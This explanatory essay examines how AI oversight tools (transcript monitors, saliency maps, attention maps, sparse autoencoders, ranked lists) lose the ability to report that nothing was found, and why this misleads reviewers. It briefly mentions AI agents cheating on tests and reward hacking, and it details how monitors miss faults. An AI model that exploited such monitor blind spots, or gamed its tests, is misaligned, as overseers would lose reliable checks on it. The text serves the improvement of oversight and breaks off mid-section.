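# Oversight tools that always highlight something: relative signals, false salience and honest null results

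## What does it mean for an oversight tool to be unable to report nothing?

An oversight tool is software that helps a person or another AI system check what an AI system is doing. It may score the system's work, mark parts of it, explain it or write a report on it. People use such tools largely because there is too much to read. An AI agent (a system that completes tasks using tools such as a web browser, deciding each step itself) leaves a transcript of its messages, its actions and their results. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, generates thousands of these transcripts, each the equivalent of dozens of pages. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it has used AI-based tools to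 find cases where a model cheated on a test.

Suppose a reviewer opens one such transcript, and a tool has coloured the most suspicious sentence dark red. The reviewer will probably take the colour as a warning, but it may mean only that this sentence scored higher than the ones around it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests a display of this general kind, a prototype interface for exposing manipulation by chatbots. In its user study, people talk to an AI assistant and then, with a moderator, review that conversation with the tool's flags on the screen.

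Suppose a tool gives every sentence in two four-sentence transcripts a raw score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it is. A raw score is the number a tool computes before any rescaling or ranking. To choose the colours, the tool then rescales each transcript's scores separately to fill the range from 0 to 1, by subtracting the transcript's lowest score and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest scores.

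| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript A, raw score | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Transcript B, raw score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Either transcript, rescaled | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two transcripts look identical on screen, even though the most suspicious sentence in A has a raw score of 0.05, which is lower than that of the least suspicious sentence in B.

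The coloured sentence is a highlight, which here means anything a tool marks for attention, such as a coloured region, a top-ranked item, an alert or a written finding. The rescaled colours are a relative signal because they show how an item compares with the other items present. An absolute signal shows how an item compares with a fixed reference that does not depend on the other items. If the tool coloured only sentences with a raw score above 0.6, it would leave A blank and mark one sentence in B. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) also calls colour scales relative or absolute, and shows one set of heat maps both ways, first with each map scaled to its own minimum and maximum, then with all of them on a common scale.

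With the fixed cut-off, the tool can report a null result on transcript A, meaning that it checked the transcript and found nothing that matters. Rescaling the colours makes this impossible, because the highest-scoring sentence always turns dark red.

Relative signals are still useful. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* presents a tool that compares how different AI models behave on the same test and highlights the kinds of behaviour that one model shows more often than others. Its developers reason that reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task) is unlikely to look the same in every model, so a comparison should reveal it. This is a sensible way for a reviewer with limited time to decide what to read first. But two well-behaved models will also differ somewhere, so a highlighted difference is not necessarily a fault.

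Absolute signals take more work because someone has to supply the fixed reference. One source is a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. *Did you lie?* (2026), a paper on lie detectors for AI models, re-implemented a detector by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that scores activations and compares the score with a threshold. In their description of the method, the detector averages the scores within each calibration sample, and the threshold is set so that only 1% of harmless samples would exceed it. Their released code instead pools the scores for individual tokens (words or parts of words) from all the samples and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile. Both procedures produce a threshold that stays fixed when a new transcript arrives, but the thresholds can differ, so a borderline transcript might be flagged under only one of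 them.

Some tool builders therefore direct users back to comparison. Petri is an open-source testing tool in which one AI model, the auditor, acts out a scenario with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The user guide, Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, advises people comparing several runs to look at the differences between scores rather than the scores themselves, because judges "are not perfectly calibrated across dimensions". This advice is reasonable for deciding which of two models behaves worse, but less helpful for deciding whether either behaves badly.

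### Where the null result gets lost

Before a reviewer sees a highlight, someone asks the tool to look for something, the tool computes a score, and software turns the score into a display. Any of these steps can remove the possibility of finding nothing.

Some scores have no value that means "none". *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sorts scores by type. A yes/no answer, a count of tool calls and a harmfulness scale from 0 to 5 can all show that something is absent. A pairwise comparison records only which of two transcripts ranks higher, so unless it allows ties, it must rate one of two harmless transcripts as more harmful. Scores that divide a fixed total have a similar limitation. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* points out that an image classifier's confidence scores must add up to one. A classifier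 whose only classes are dog and cat will therefore give at least 0.5 to one of them for a photograph of a teapot.

Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, are a less obvious case. They are pictures that assign each part of an input a share of the credit for a model's output. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give the example of a heat map over a photograph of a cat that highlights the ears, leading the viewer to conclude that they mattered most to the network's decision. They also explain that for a zero to be meaningful, any input feature the network does not depend on should receive no salience. A method that fails this condition can highlight the ears whether or not the network used them, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that a striking graphic can produce a strong feeling of understanding either way.

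A tool may also compute a good score but lose the null result when it displays that score. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, describes Grad-CAM, a method for making attribution maps of images. Grad-CAM sets every negative value to zero, so its raw map has a floor. It then scales the map to run from 0 to 1 "for visualization purposes", so a faint map reaches the same top colour as a strong one. Other methods set the display using data from outside the individual image. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method for mapping where a given concept appears in an image, fixes the ends of its scale for each concept using examples that contain the concept and random examples. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) pools the values from a whole set of images and hides any region that falls below a chosen percentile of the pool. A single image can therefore come out blank, but the whole set cannot, because some region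 always lies above the percentile.

A "top ten" list also has ten entries whatever the scores are, as long as there are ten items to rank. Petri's judge writes "Highlights" for each transcript, which Meridian Labs describes as interesting moments. They cover more than is needed to explain the scores, to let a reader follow the audit from them alone. So even a transcript that scores 1 for every kind of bad behaviour comes with marked passages. This is harmless in a summary, but a reader who takes the passages for warnings will misread it.

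A display can also fail by hiding null results that the tool recorded. In an example for Inspect Scout, a program for searching transcripts, Meridian Labs recommends storing the presence of a refusal as true or false, partly so that the default view can leave out transcripts without one. This makes the view quicker to read, but someone who sees only the refusals can't tell whether they came from ten transcripts or ten thousand.

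The request matters most with tools that report in words, because these are often AI models following written instructions. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, another page of the Scout documentation, describes a scanner (an automated check on transcripts) that answers "Did the assistant refuse the user's request?" with yes or no, so it can report that there was no refusal. Another scanner must choose between "misconfiguration" and "tool_error", which leaves it no correct answer for a transcript with neither fault. A later version of that scanner returns a list of such entries, which can be empty if it finds neither fault. The AI reviewers that CAISI uses can also report nothing. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, they return "any applicable scores" for a transcript, which may be none. Dubois and colleagues build a refusal scanner as a running example and make "no refusal"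 the first of its four categories. They also suggest adding an "other" category, but this is for findings that fit no existing label, not for transcripts with no finding.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) goes further and penalizes needless interventions. In its experiments, an AI supervisor watches an agent work in a simulated office and must choose "proceed" or "intervene" before each irreversible action. The instructions warn the supervisor that letting the agent make a mistake and interrupting an agent that was going to succeed both count against it. This gives the supervisor a reason to leave a sound action alone, which it would not have if it were told only to find the mistake.

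### Errors, and how reviewers respond to them

A tool that can return a null result can be wrong in two ways. It can highlight a harmless case (a false alarm) or fail to highlight a harmful one (a miss). Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful, a base rate of 1%. The tool flags 8 of the 10 and misses 2, so its sensitivity (the share of harmful cases it flags) is 80%. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless transcripts, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer now has 107 flagged transcripts, of which 8 are harmful, so the positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) is about 7%.

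Now suppose the reviewer has the tool that colours a sentence in every transcript. If the reviewer treats any colour as a flag on the transcript, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are both 100%. The positive predictive value falls to the base rate of 1%, so the flag adds no information. The colours may still help the reviewer find the worst sentence in a harmful transcript, but they cannot help identify which 10 transcripts are harmful.

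Two terms for how highlights affect people come mainly from medicine and aviation, where automated warnings have a longer history. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention to alerts when they receive many that do not matter. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government health agency, stresses that clinicians come to ignore critical alerts along with trivial ones. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) describes a nurse on a night shift who receives a third sepsis warning about patients she has examined and considers stable. After weeks of false positives, she dismisses it by reflex.

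Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion, or its lack of one, over other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of error that result. A doctor makes a commission error by withholding a safe medicine because of a false alert, and an omission error by overlooking a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared. Limongi's example of an omission error is a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything".

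The term "automation bias" also appears in the EU AI Act. Its section on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to interpret a system's output correctly. The Act describes the bias as over-reliance on "output" and does not mention cases where a system reports nothing. For a tool that can return null results, those cases matter just as much, because reviewers will rely on them too.

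### Nothing found, not checked, cannot tell

A blank screen could mean that the tool checked and found nothing, that it never checked, or that it checked but could not reach a result. Health records have long had this ambiguity, since an empty allergy list might reflect a careful interview or no interview at all. The record-keeping standard HL7 therefore has separate codes for why a list is empty, including "nil known" and "not asked". "Nil known" means that a clinician has judged, "after reasonable investigation", that there is nothing to list. Under the standard, a computer may not assume this merely because it has no other information.

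Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing AI models, similarly separates wrong answers from answers it could not grade. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash during grading, and one unreadable reply from the AI grader. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, one right out of two graded, and records the crash and the unreadable reply separately. Counting them as wrong answers would have given 0.25. If the four samples were transcripts being checked for misconduct, with one flagged, one clean and two without a verdict, the equivalent report would be one problem in two transcripts checked. Reporting one problem in four would imply that the two transcripts without a verdict were clean.

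Ordinary code can easily erase these distinctions. *Inspect Scout*, the introductory page for Meridian Labs' Scout, includes a sample scanner that uses an AI model to judge whether a faulty test environment prevented an agent from finishing its task. The scanner stores "true" if the first word of the model's reply is "yes" and "false" otherwise. A reply that began "I cannot tell" would therefore be stored as "false", the same value as a clear "no", although the full reply is also saved. An example on the *LLM Scanner* page allows the answer "UNSURE" but converts it to 0.5, halfway between no and yes. Ten transcripts marked "UNSURE" then have the same average as five clear "yes" answers and five clear "no" answers.

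Developers do fix such gaps. When Scout is used as a grader and returns an explanation but no value, it now keeps the result under the label "no answer". Before a release on 6 May 2026, it dropped the score (Meridian Labs, 2026). However, Inspect's default averaging still converts that label to zero before computing any totals.

A tool can also complete a check that could never have found anything. Petri's judge scores the audit as well as the model under test. Meridian Labs tells users to read the audit scores first, because if the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario, the remaining scores "reflect noise, not behavior". In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge gives a model 1 out of 10 for awareness of being tested, with the explanation "No indication the target suspected an evaluation." This is a finding about the model if the scenario held together, but it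 belongs under "cannot tell" if the scenario fell apart after two messages.

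## Why does a heat map or ranked list always have something at the top?

Even if a tool computes informative raw scores, a single calculation can then hide a null result. Rescaling did this to the two transcripts that looked identical on screen despite very different scores. Several other common operations have a similar effect, though they discard different information. The table shows what three of them do to three sets of scores, where higher means more suspicious.

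| Raw scores | Min-max rescaling | Softmax | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | third item first |
| −9, −9, −8 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | third item first |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | third item first |

The third item ranks first every time. Softmax at least shows that the items in the last row are almost equal. Only the raw scores in the table show that the second row is ten points lower than the first.

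### Rescaling by the highest and lowest score

Min-max rescaling replaces each score *s* with

(*s* − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the display. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes it as the most frequently used method in its field, which uses heat maps to locate objects in images. The formula removes both the level of the scores and their spread. If someone adds 5 to every score, or multiplies every score by 0.001, the picture stays the same.

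The only exception is when all the scores are equal. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) requires the maximum and minimum to differ in its formula, which would otherwise divide by zero. Equal scores ought to give a blank map, but they cause an error unless the programmer handles that case separately. Computed scores are rarely all exactly equal, and a difference in the sixth decimal place is enough to fill the whole colour range.

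Rescaling lets people compare maps whose values cover different ranges, as *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains. But it also makes every rescaled score depend on the lowest and highest scores. For example, the scores −10, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 become 0, 0.93, 0.94 and 1, so three of the four items look alarming because the other is unusually low. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* found this in real images, where an exceptionally low minimum could make almost the entire picture count as the object.

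Sometimes a heat map's scale is the only part of it that depends on the model's decision, and rescaling the map removes it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied attribution methods that pass credit backwards through a network, one layer at a time. For several of these methods, the repeated multiplication pushes the map towards a single fixed pattern, whatever credit the last layer sends back. In the worst case, the last layer, which determines the prediction, can change only the map's scale. Sixt and colleagues call this scaling "irrelevant as saliency maps are normalized". The normalized map then doesn't depend on the last layer.

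The same formula can leave a map blank if its limits are fixed, as in *Visual-TCAV*, which takes them from example images. Anything below the lower limit becomes zero, so a photograph with no stripes can produce a blank map for "striped".

### Softmax and the weight that has to go somewhere

Softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weight for item *i* is

exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

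Adding a constant *c* to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by exp(*c*) and this factor cancels. Softmax preserves the differences between scores, since the ratio of two weights is exp(sᵢ − sⱼ). It therefore discards less than min-max rescaling, but it still discards the scores' overall level, which a reviewer needs to recognize a null result.

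The same limitation applies inside language models, which also use softmax. Most are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores that token and the ones before it, then applies softmax to turn the scores into attention weights. Its output is the weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. Some tools display the weights as a heat map over the text. Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot exclude every token by giving them all low weights.

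Many heads put the attention they don't need elsewhere on one uninformative token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. If the vector for that token is close to zero, the head's output is close to zero too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in one model the first token received 46.7% of attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need attention sinks to solve some tasks. In the task studied, the model must output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If the head gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens at a position without the trigger, it would have to shrink their content to almost nothing to output zero, and then it could not report their average at the trigger. A single-layer model with a small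 enough error must therefore use the first token as a sink, putting nearly all its weight there at every position without the trigger. For deeper models, the paper proves only that a sink must occur in at least one layer at some position.

Ran-Milo also shows that the model puts weight on the first token because softmax forces the weights to sum to one. When softmax is replaced with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, the weights no longer have to sum to one, and a model can solve the task with no weight on the first token. He points to similar behaviour in real models. One attention head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code and dormant on ordinary text.

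A sink can serve as a learned null option, but an attention map does not show whether it does. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in image models. One kind has a near-zero vector and lets the head do nothing. The other has a vector of ordinary size and sends the same information to many positions. Both appear on the map as a bright vertical stripe. In their tests, setting the vector to zero had little effect for the first kind, but removing the second kind's contribution had a larger effect.

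A tool builder might hide the first token, the attention sink, because it is distracting, then rescale the other weights to sum to one. This would discard the null result. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that when the sink's vector is close to zero, the head's output is the rescaled average of the other tokens multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. If the sink has 99% of the weight, the multiplier is 0.01 and the head is almost idle. The rescaled map omits this multiplier, so it could look the same as the map for a fully active head.

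Another approach is to give softmax an explicit null option. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) analyses a variant called softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator. Because 1 equals exp(0), this is equivalent to adding a "none of these" option with a score fixed at zero. The scores 1, 1 and 2 then receive 93% of the weight between them, and the null option receives 7%. The scores −9, −9 and −8 together receive less than 0.1%. An oversight tool could do the same, but only if zero means something on its raw scale. If its harmless items typically score 5, the null option will usually receive almost no weight.

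Trained models do not always use a null option as the designer intended. *What Broke & Why* describes a gate that can multiply a head's output by almost zero and reports that training with it cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Fesser and colleagues found that gating removed the do-nothing sinks they could detect but increased the sinks that share information. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink score for each head. The score absorbed much of the spare attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink, and the developers left the feature out of their final design.

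### Attributions that add up to the output

Some attribution methods do preserve an absolute quantity. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, which explains a network's output *F(x)* by comparing the input *x* with a baseline input *x′*, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and measures at each point how strongly the output responds to each feature. The attribution for feature *i* is

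aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

These attributions sum to *F(x)* − *F(x′)*, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline *x′* for which *F(x′)* is near zero, so that the total is close to *F(x)*.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, have the same property. They average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) calls the property local accuracy, meaning that a base value plus all the attributions equals the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two approaches on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley method gives half to each, so the two maps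 would look different even though the attributions in each add up to 1.

The total of a message's attributions is useful to an overseer. Suppose a harmfulness classifier scores the baseline 0.01, one message 0.03 and another 0.95. The attributions sum to 0.02 for the first message and 0.94 for the second. If the software then divides each map by its own highest value, the strongest word in each message gets the top colour, and the difference between the totals disappears.

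*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Rescaling discards the magnitude, and taking absolute values discards the sign. Two attributions of +0.50 and −0.48 sum to 0.02, but their absolute values sum to 0.98. Evidence that a message is harmless then looks like evidence that it is harmful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows maps with absolute values as well as maps that avoid this problem by using different colours for positive and negative importance.

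Absolute values distort a heat map more when they are taken earlier in the calculation. In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) made Grad-CAM maps for the classes that a network rated most and least likely in each image. The correlation between the two maps averaged 0.03, but it rose to 0.69 when the researchers took absolute values before combining the network's internal signals. The modified maps still highlighted prominent objects, but they depended much less on which class they were supposed to explain.

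*Visual-TCAV* combines an absolute scale with a relative one. Its maps use fixed limits, but its scores for how much a concept contributed to a class are relative. To calculate these scores, the method keeps only the positive attributions and sets their total to the class's rise in score above the baseline, divided by the largest such rise for any class. Before the method weights the result by concept, the class with the largest rise therefore always has a total of 1, even if that rise was tiny.

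Printing the unscaled total beside a map would restore some of the lost information, but a small total is still ambiguous because strong evidence on both sides can cancel out. A correct total also doesn't guarantee a correct map. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, point out that the usual methods start from a given label and look for the parts of the image that support it. They argue that such maps can misrepresent the model even when they satisfy completeness. The Shapley total also depends on the value function, which assigns an output to each subset of features and which someone has to choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the proof that three axioms lead to a unique answer, but this holds only once the value function is fixed.

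### Top-k selection and sparse autoencoders

A list of the *k* highest-scoring items leaves out the scores of all the other items, and often the scores of the listed items too. Some sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret a model's activations, apply the same selection rule.

A model's activations at one token form a long list of numbers, and a single number may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent this list using a few features from a much larger set. Its encoder gives each feature a score and sets most of the scores to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining score by a direction learned for that feature and adds the results to approximate the original activations. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation. Researchers can then label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

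Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. Earlier designs kept the number of active features low by penalizing total activation during training, so the number could vary between tokens. Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the *k* highest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. One limitation they list is that TopK "forces every token to use exactly k latents", or features. A tool that lists the active features would therefore list as many for a comma as for a threat.

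The count may not be exactly *k*, because Gao and colleagues' code also sets negative scores to zero. They found that the *k* highest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of *k*. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *k*th highest score is often negative when *k* is large. In that case, *k* is an upper limit.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that lets the number of active features vary between tokens. It pools the scores from a batch of *n* tokens and keeps the highest *n* × *k*, an average of *k* per token. In one test, some tokens activated a single feature and others more than 80. The marker that opens each text, whose activations contain little information, activated very few. After training, the method replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold, based on the average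 of the smallest active score in each of several batches. Whether a feature is active then no longer depends on the other scores.

*SoftSAE* (2026) and *AdaptiveK* (2025) instead adjust the number of active features to the complexity of each input. This gives shorter descriptions of simple inputs, but a complicated but harmless contract would still activate many features. A reader therefore can't tell from the length of the list whether anything is wrong.

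An overseer could look for a particular feature, such as one labelled "deception", and treat its absence as a null result. With TopK, however, a feature can be absent because others outscored it. Huang and colleagues measured how often a feature active on a text stayed active when the text was paraphrased. For rare features in the small model GPT-2, this rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as *k*, the number of features kept, rose from 32 to 128. It fell because scores near the cut-off became more crowded. The share of inputs where the last feature kept and the first one dropped were almost tied rose from 10% to 54%, and a slight change of wording could then reverse their order. Some of these features may have tracked particular words, in which case they should switch off when a paraphrase removes those words.

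### Ranks, percentiles and preferences

A rank keeps the order of the scores and discards the distances between them. The scores 0.90, 0.05 and 0.04 have the same ranks as 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. A percentile expresses a rank as a share, so 95% of scores lie at or below the 95th percentile. A tool that marks every item above the 95th percentile of the current items will mark about 5% of them on any day, barring ties. RectGrad, one of the attribution methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, applies a similar rule within its calculation. At the recommended setting, it sets the lowest 98% of its internal signal to zero and passes on the top 2%, however weak.

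Percentiles depend on the comparison group. In the pooled method of *Feature Accentuation*, a value *u* becomes 0 if it is at or below a lower percentile P₁, 1 if it is at or above an upper percentile P₂, and (*u* − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁) in between. Adding fifty images with very strong values to the set can make a region in an existing image fade from view, even though that image has not changed. A percentile taken from a fixed collection of harmless examples, like the threshold in the lie detector described earlier, does not have this problem.

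Pairwise comparisons lose the absolute level before the tool has computed any scores. Suppose that a judge reads transcripts two at a time and picks the more harmful of each pair. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a score θ for each transcript. It gives the probability that the judge picks *i* over *j* as

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

A score difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change its predictions. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) therefore requires the scores to sum to zero. Under this convention, some transcripts in an entirely harmless batch will have positive harmfulness scores, unless they all tie.

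The same issue affects reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. They are commonly used to pick the highest-scoring of *N* generated answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, warn that this may return the least bad of *N* unacceptable answers. They let the people who label the training data reject all the answers, and fix the score for rejection at zero. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would choose it over rejecting everything, so a positive score means the answer is acceptable. In their experiments, a system with a threshold based on these scores returned 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary selection.

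Rho and Lee also describe an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labellers could mark a pair "Neither response is valid". The dataset's developers excluded these null results when preparing the data.

Even a model trained with a rejection option can have its zero point shifted. Suppose labellers judge answers one at a time and reject 10% of them, and a developer then resamples the data so that rejections make up half. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score falls by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, so an answer that nine out of ten labellers would accept now scores zero. The ranking stays the same, so a developer who checks only the ranking will not notice the shift.

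### The highest of many harmless scores

The number of items also affects how striking the top one looks. Suppose every item is harmless and the scores are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of items | Expected highest score | Chance that at least one score exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.3% |
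| 100 | 2.51 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 74% |

If Φ(*t*) is the probability that one score is at most *t*, the probability that all *n* scores are at most *t* is Φ(*t*)ⁿ. That probability shrinks as *n* grows, so the highest score tends to rise. The rise is slow, because the expected maximum cannot exceed √(2 ln *n*), which is 3.7 for a thousand items and 5.3 for a million.

This is a problem for absolute signals too. A cut-off of 3 would rarely mark anything in a harmless transcript of ten sentences, but in about three quarters of harmless transcripts with 1,000 sentences it would mark at least one. The cut-off has to allow for the number of items, and statisticians have standard corrections for this. Real scores will not match the table exactly. Neighbouring sentences often score alike, which lowers the expected maximum, while a distribution with more extreme values than the normal distribution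 raises it.

Noise can also push a real fault off the top of the list. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is harmful, and its score averages 3 standard deviations above the mean of the others, with the same spread. It will come first only about 40% of the time. Rho and Lee found a related problem with reward models. As the number of candidate answers rose from 1 to 32, the number of unacceptable answers accepted more than doubled, probably because each extra candidate is another chance for a scoring error to put a bad answer first.

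### When a ranking is enough

Ranking is the right method when the amount of reading is fixed in advance. Suppose a reviewer will read exactly 20 transcripts and wants to find as many harmful ones as possible. The best choice is the 20 most likely to be harmful, because replacing any of these with a less likely one would lower the expected number of harmful transcripts found. Only the order matters, so this reviewer loses nothing if the display discards everything else. The tool's developers also don't have to find a meaningful cut-off.

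Choosing a cut-off score can be difficult. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from monitors that check AI agents for unsafe behaviour. Depending on the monitor and dataset, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. True and false alarms were mixed together throughout the range of the monitors' own scores, so no cut-off could separate them cleanly. Yan and colleagues therefore built a system that puts the most likely false alarms first, for a reviewer who will inspect a fixed number. When the reviewer could inspect 5% of the alarms, the system found 33.3% more false alarms than the strongest competing method they tested. This improvement did not require anyone to decide how high a score must be to matter.

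However, the argument for ranking assumes that the reviewer should read 20 transcripts. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 transcripts on Monday, when none are harmful, and another 1,000 on Tuesday, when 100 are. On Monday the reviewer should read none, and on Tuesday stopping at 20 leaves at least 80 harmful transcripts unread. The ranks run from 1 to 1,000 on both days, so the reviewer cannot tell from them whether to read none or a hundred.

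To decide how many transcripts to read, the reviewer has to weigh the time it takes to read one against the expected benefit. If reading a transcript takes 10 minutes and catching a harmful one saves 500 minutes of later work, it is worth reading any transcript with more than a 2% chance of being harmful. A transcript's rank doesn't give that probability, because it only shows how the transcript compares with the others.

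A reviewer who can read only a fixed number of transcripts still has a problem if they must divide that number between several lists. For example, if 50 agents each have their own ranked list and the reviewer can read 100 transcripts, they might take the top two from each list. If one agent produced all the harmful transcripts, the reviewer will then find at most two of them. Raw scores on a common scale would let the reviewer merge the lists and concentrate on that agent, but this wouldn't work if the tool had rescaled the scores within each list, because every list would have a top score of 1.

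A reviewer can partly make up for this by reading down each list until the transcripts stop looking harmful. The reviewer's judgement then provides the fixed reference that the display lacks. This works only if the harmful transcripts are near the top, and on a day like Monday the reviewer still has to read several harmless transcripts before stopping.

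## Do explanation tools find patterns in networks that have learned nothing?

A fixed cut-off will sometimes mark a harmless transcript just because it is long. Brain imaging has a well-known example of the same error. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what each person was feeling.

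The scanner records a signal at thousands of points called voxels. The software tested whether each voxel's signal differed between the periods with photographs and those of rest. The cut-off was *p* < 0.001, which a voxel with no real response passes one time in a thousand, so about eight of the 8,064 voxels searched should pass by chance. Sixteen passed, and several of them formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Bennett and colleagues' journal article of the same name (2010) reports a second, smaller cluster in the spinal column. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, partly because the software blurs the image, so chance results tend to clump and look like a small active region.

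Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the chance of any false alarm in the scan, and the other limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels it marks. Neither marked any voxels, even with the limit relaxed from 5% to 25%. All the major software packages already offered such corrections, but researchers did not always use them. In 2008, 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* used them, as did 9 of 42 presenters at a later conference session. Others relied on a strict cut-off and ignored small clusters. The article cites simulations in which one such rule found "active" clusters in random noise almost every time. The study won an Ig Nobel prize and, according to the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, changed how researchers think about these corrections.

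The corrections removed the salmon's apparent signal because it was noise. A neural network with random weights (the numbers that training would normally adjust) is a harder case because it still turns inputs into outputs consistently. A tool can therefore find strong, repeatable patterns in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers test for this by running the tool on a null model, a system known to lack what the tool is meant to detect.

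The choice of null model matters. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts inside networks trained to solve equations. It first considered shuffling each concept's values across points in space and time, but every concept easily beat its shuffled version. Shuffling destroys smoothness, and even a random network computes many smooth functions of its input. *PhysSAE* therefore compared each trained network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations.

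### Heat maps of untrained image classifiers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* brought this kind of test to attribution maps in 2018, using two null models. For the first, the researchers replaced an image classifier's weights with random values, working back from the last layer until nothing learned remained. For the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, though it did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different for a null model. The paper gives the example of randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanation stays the same, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

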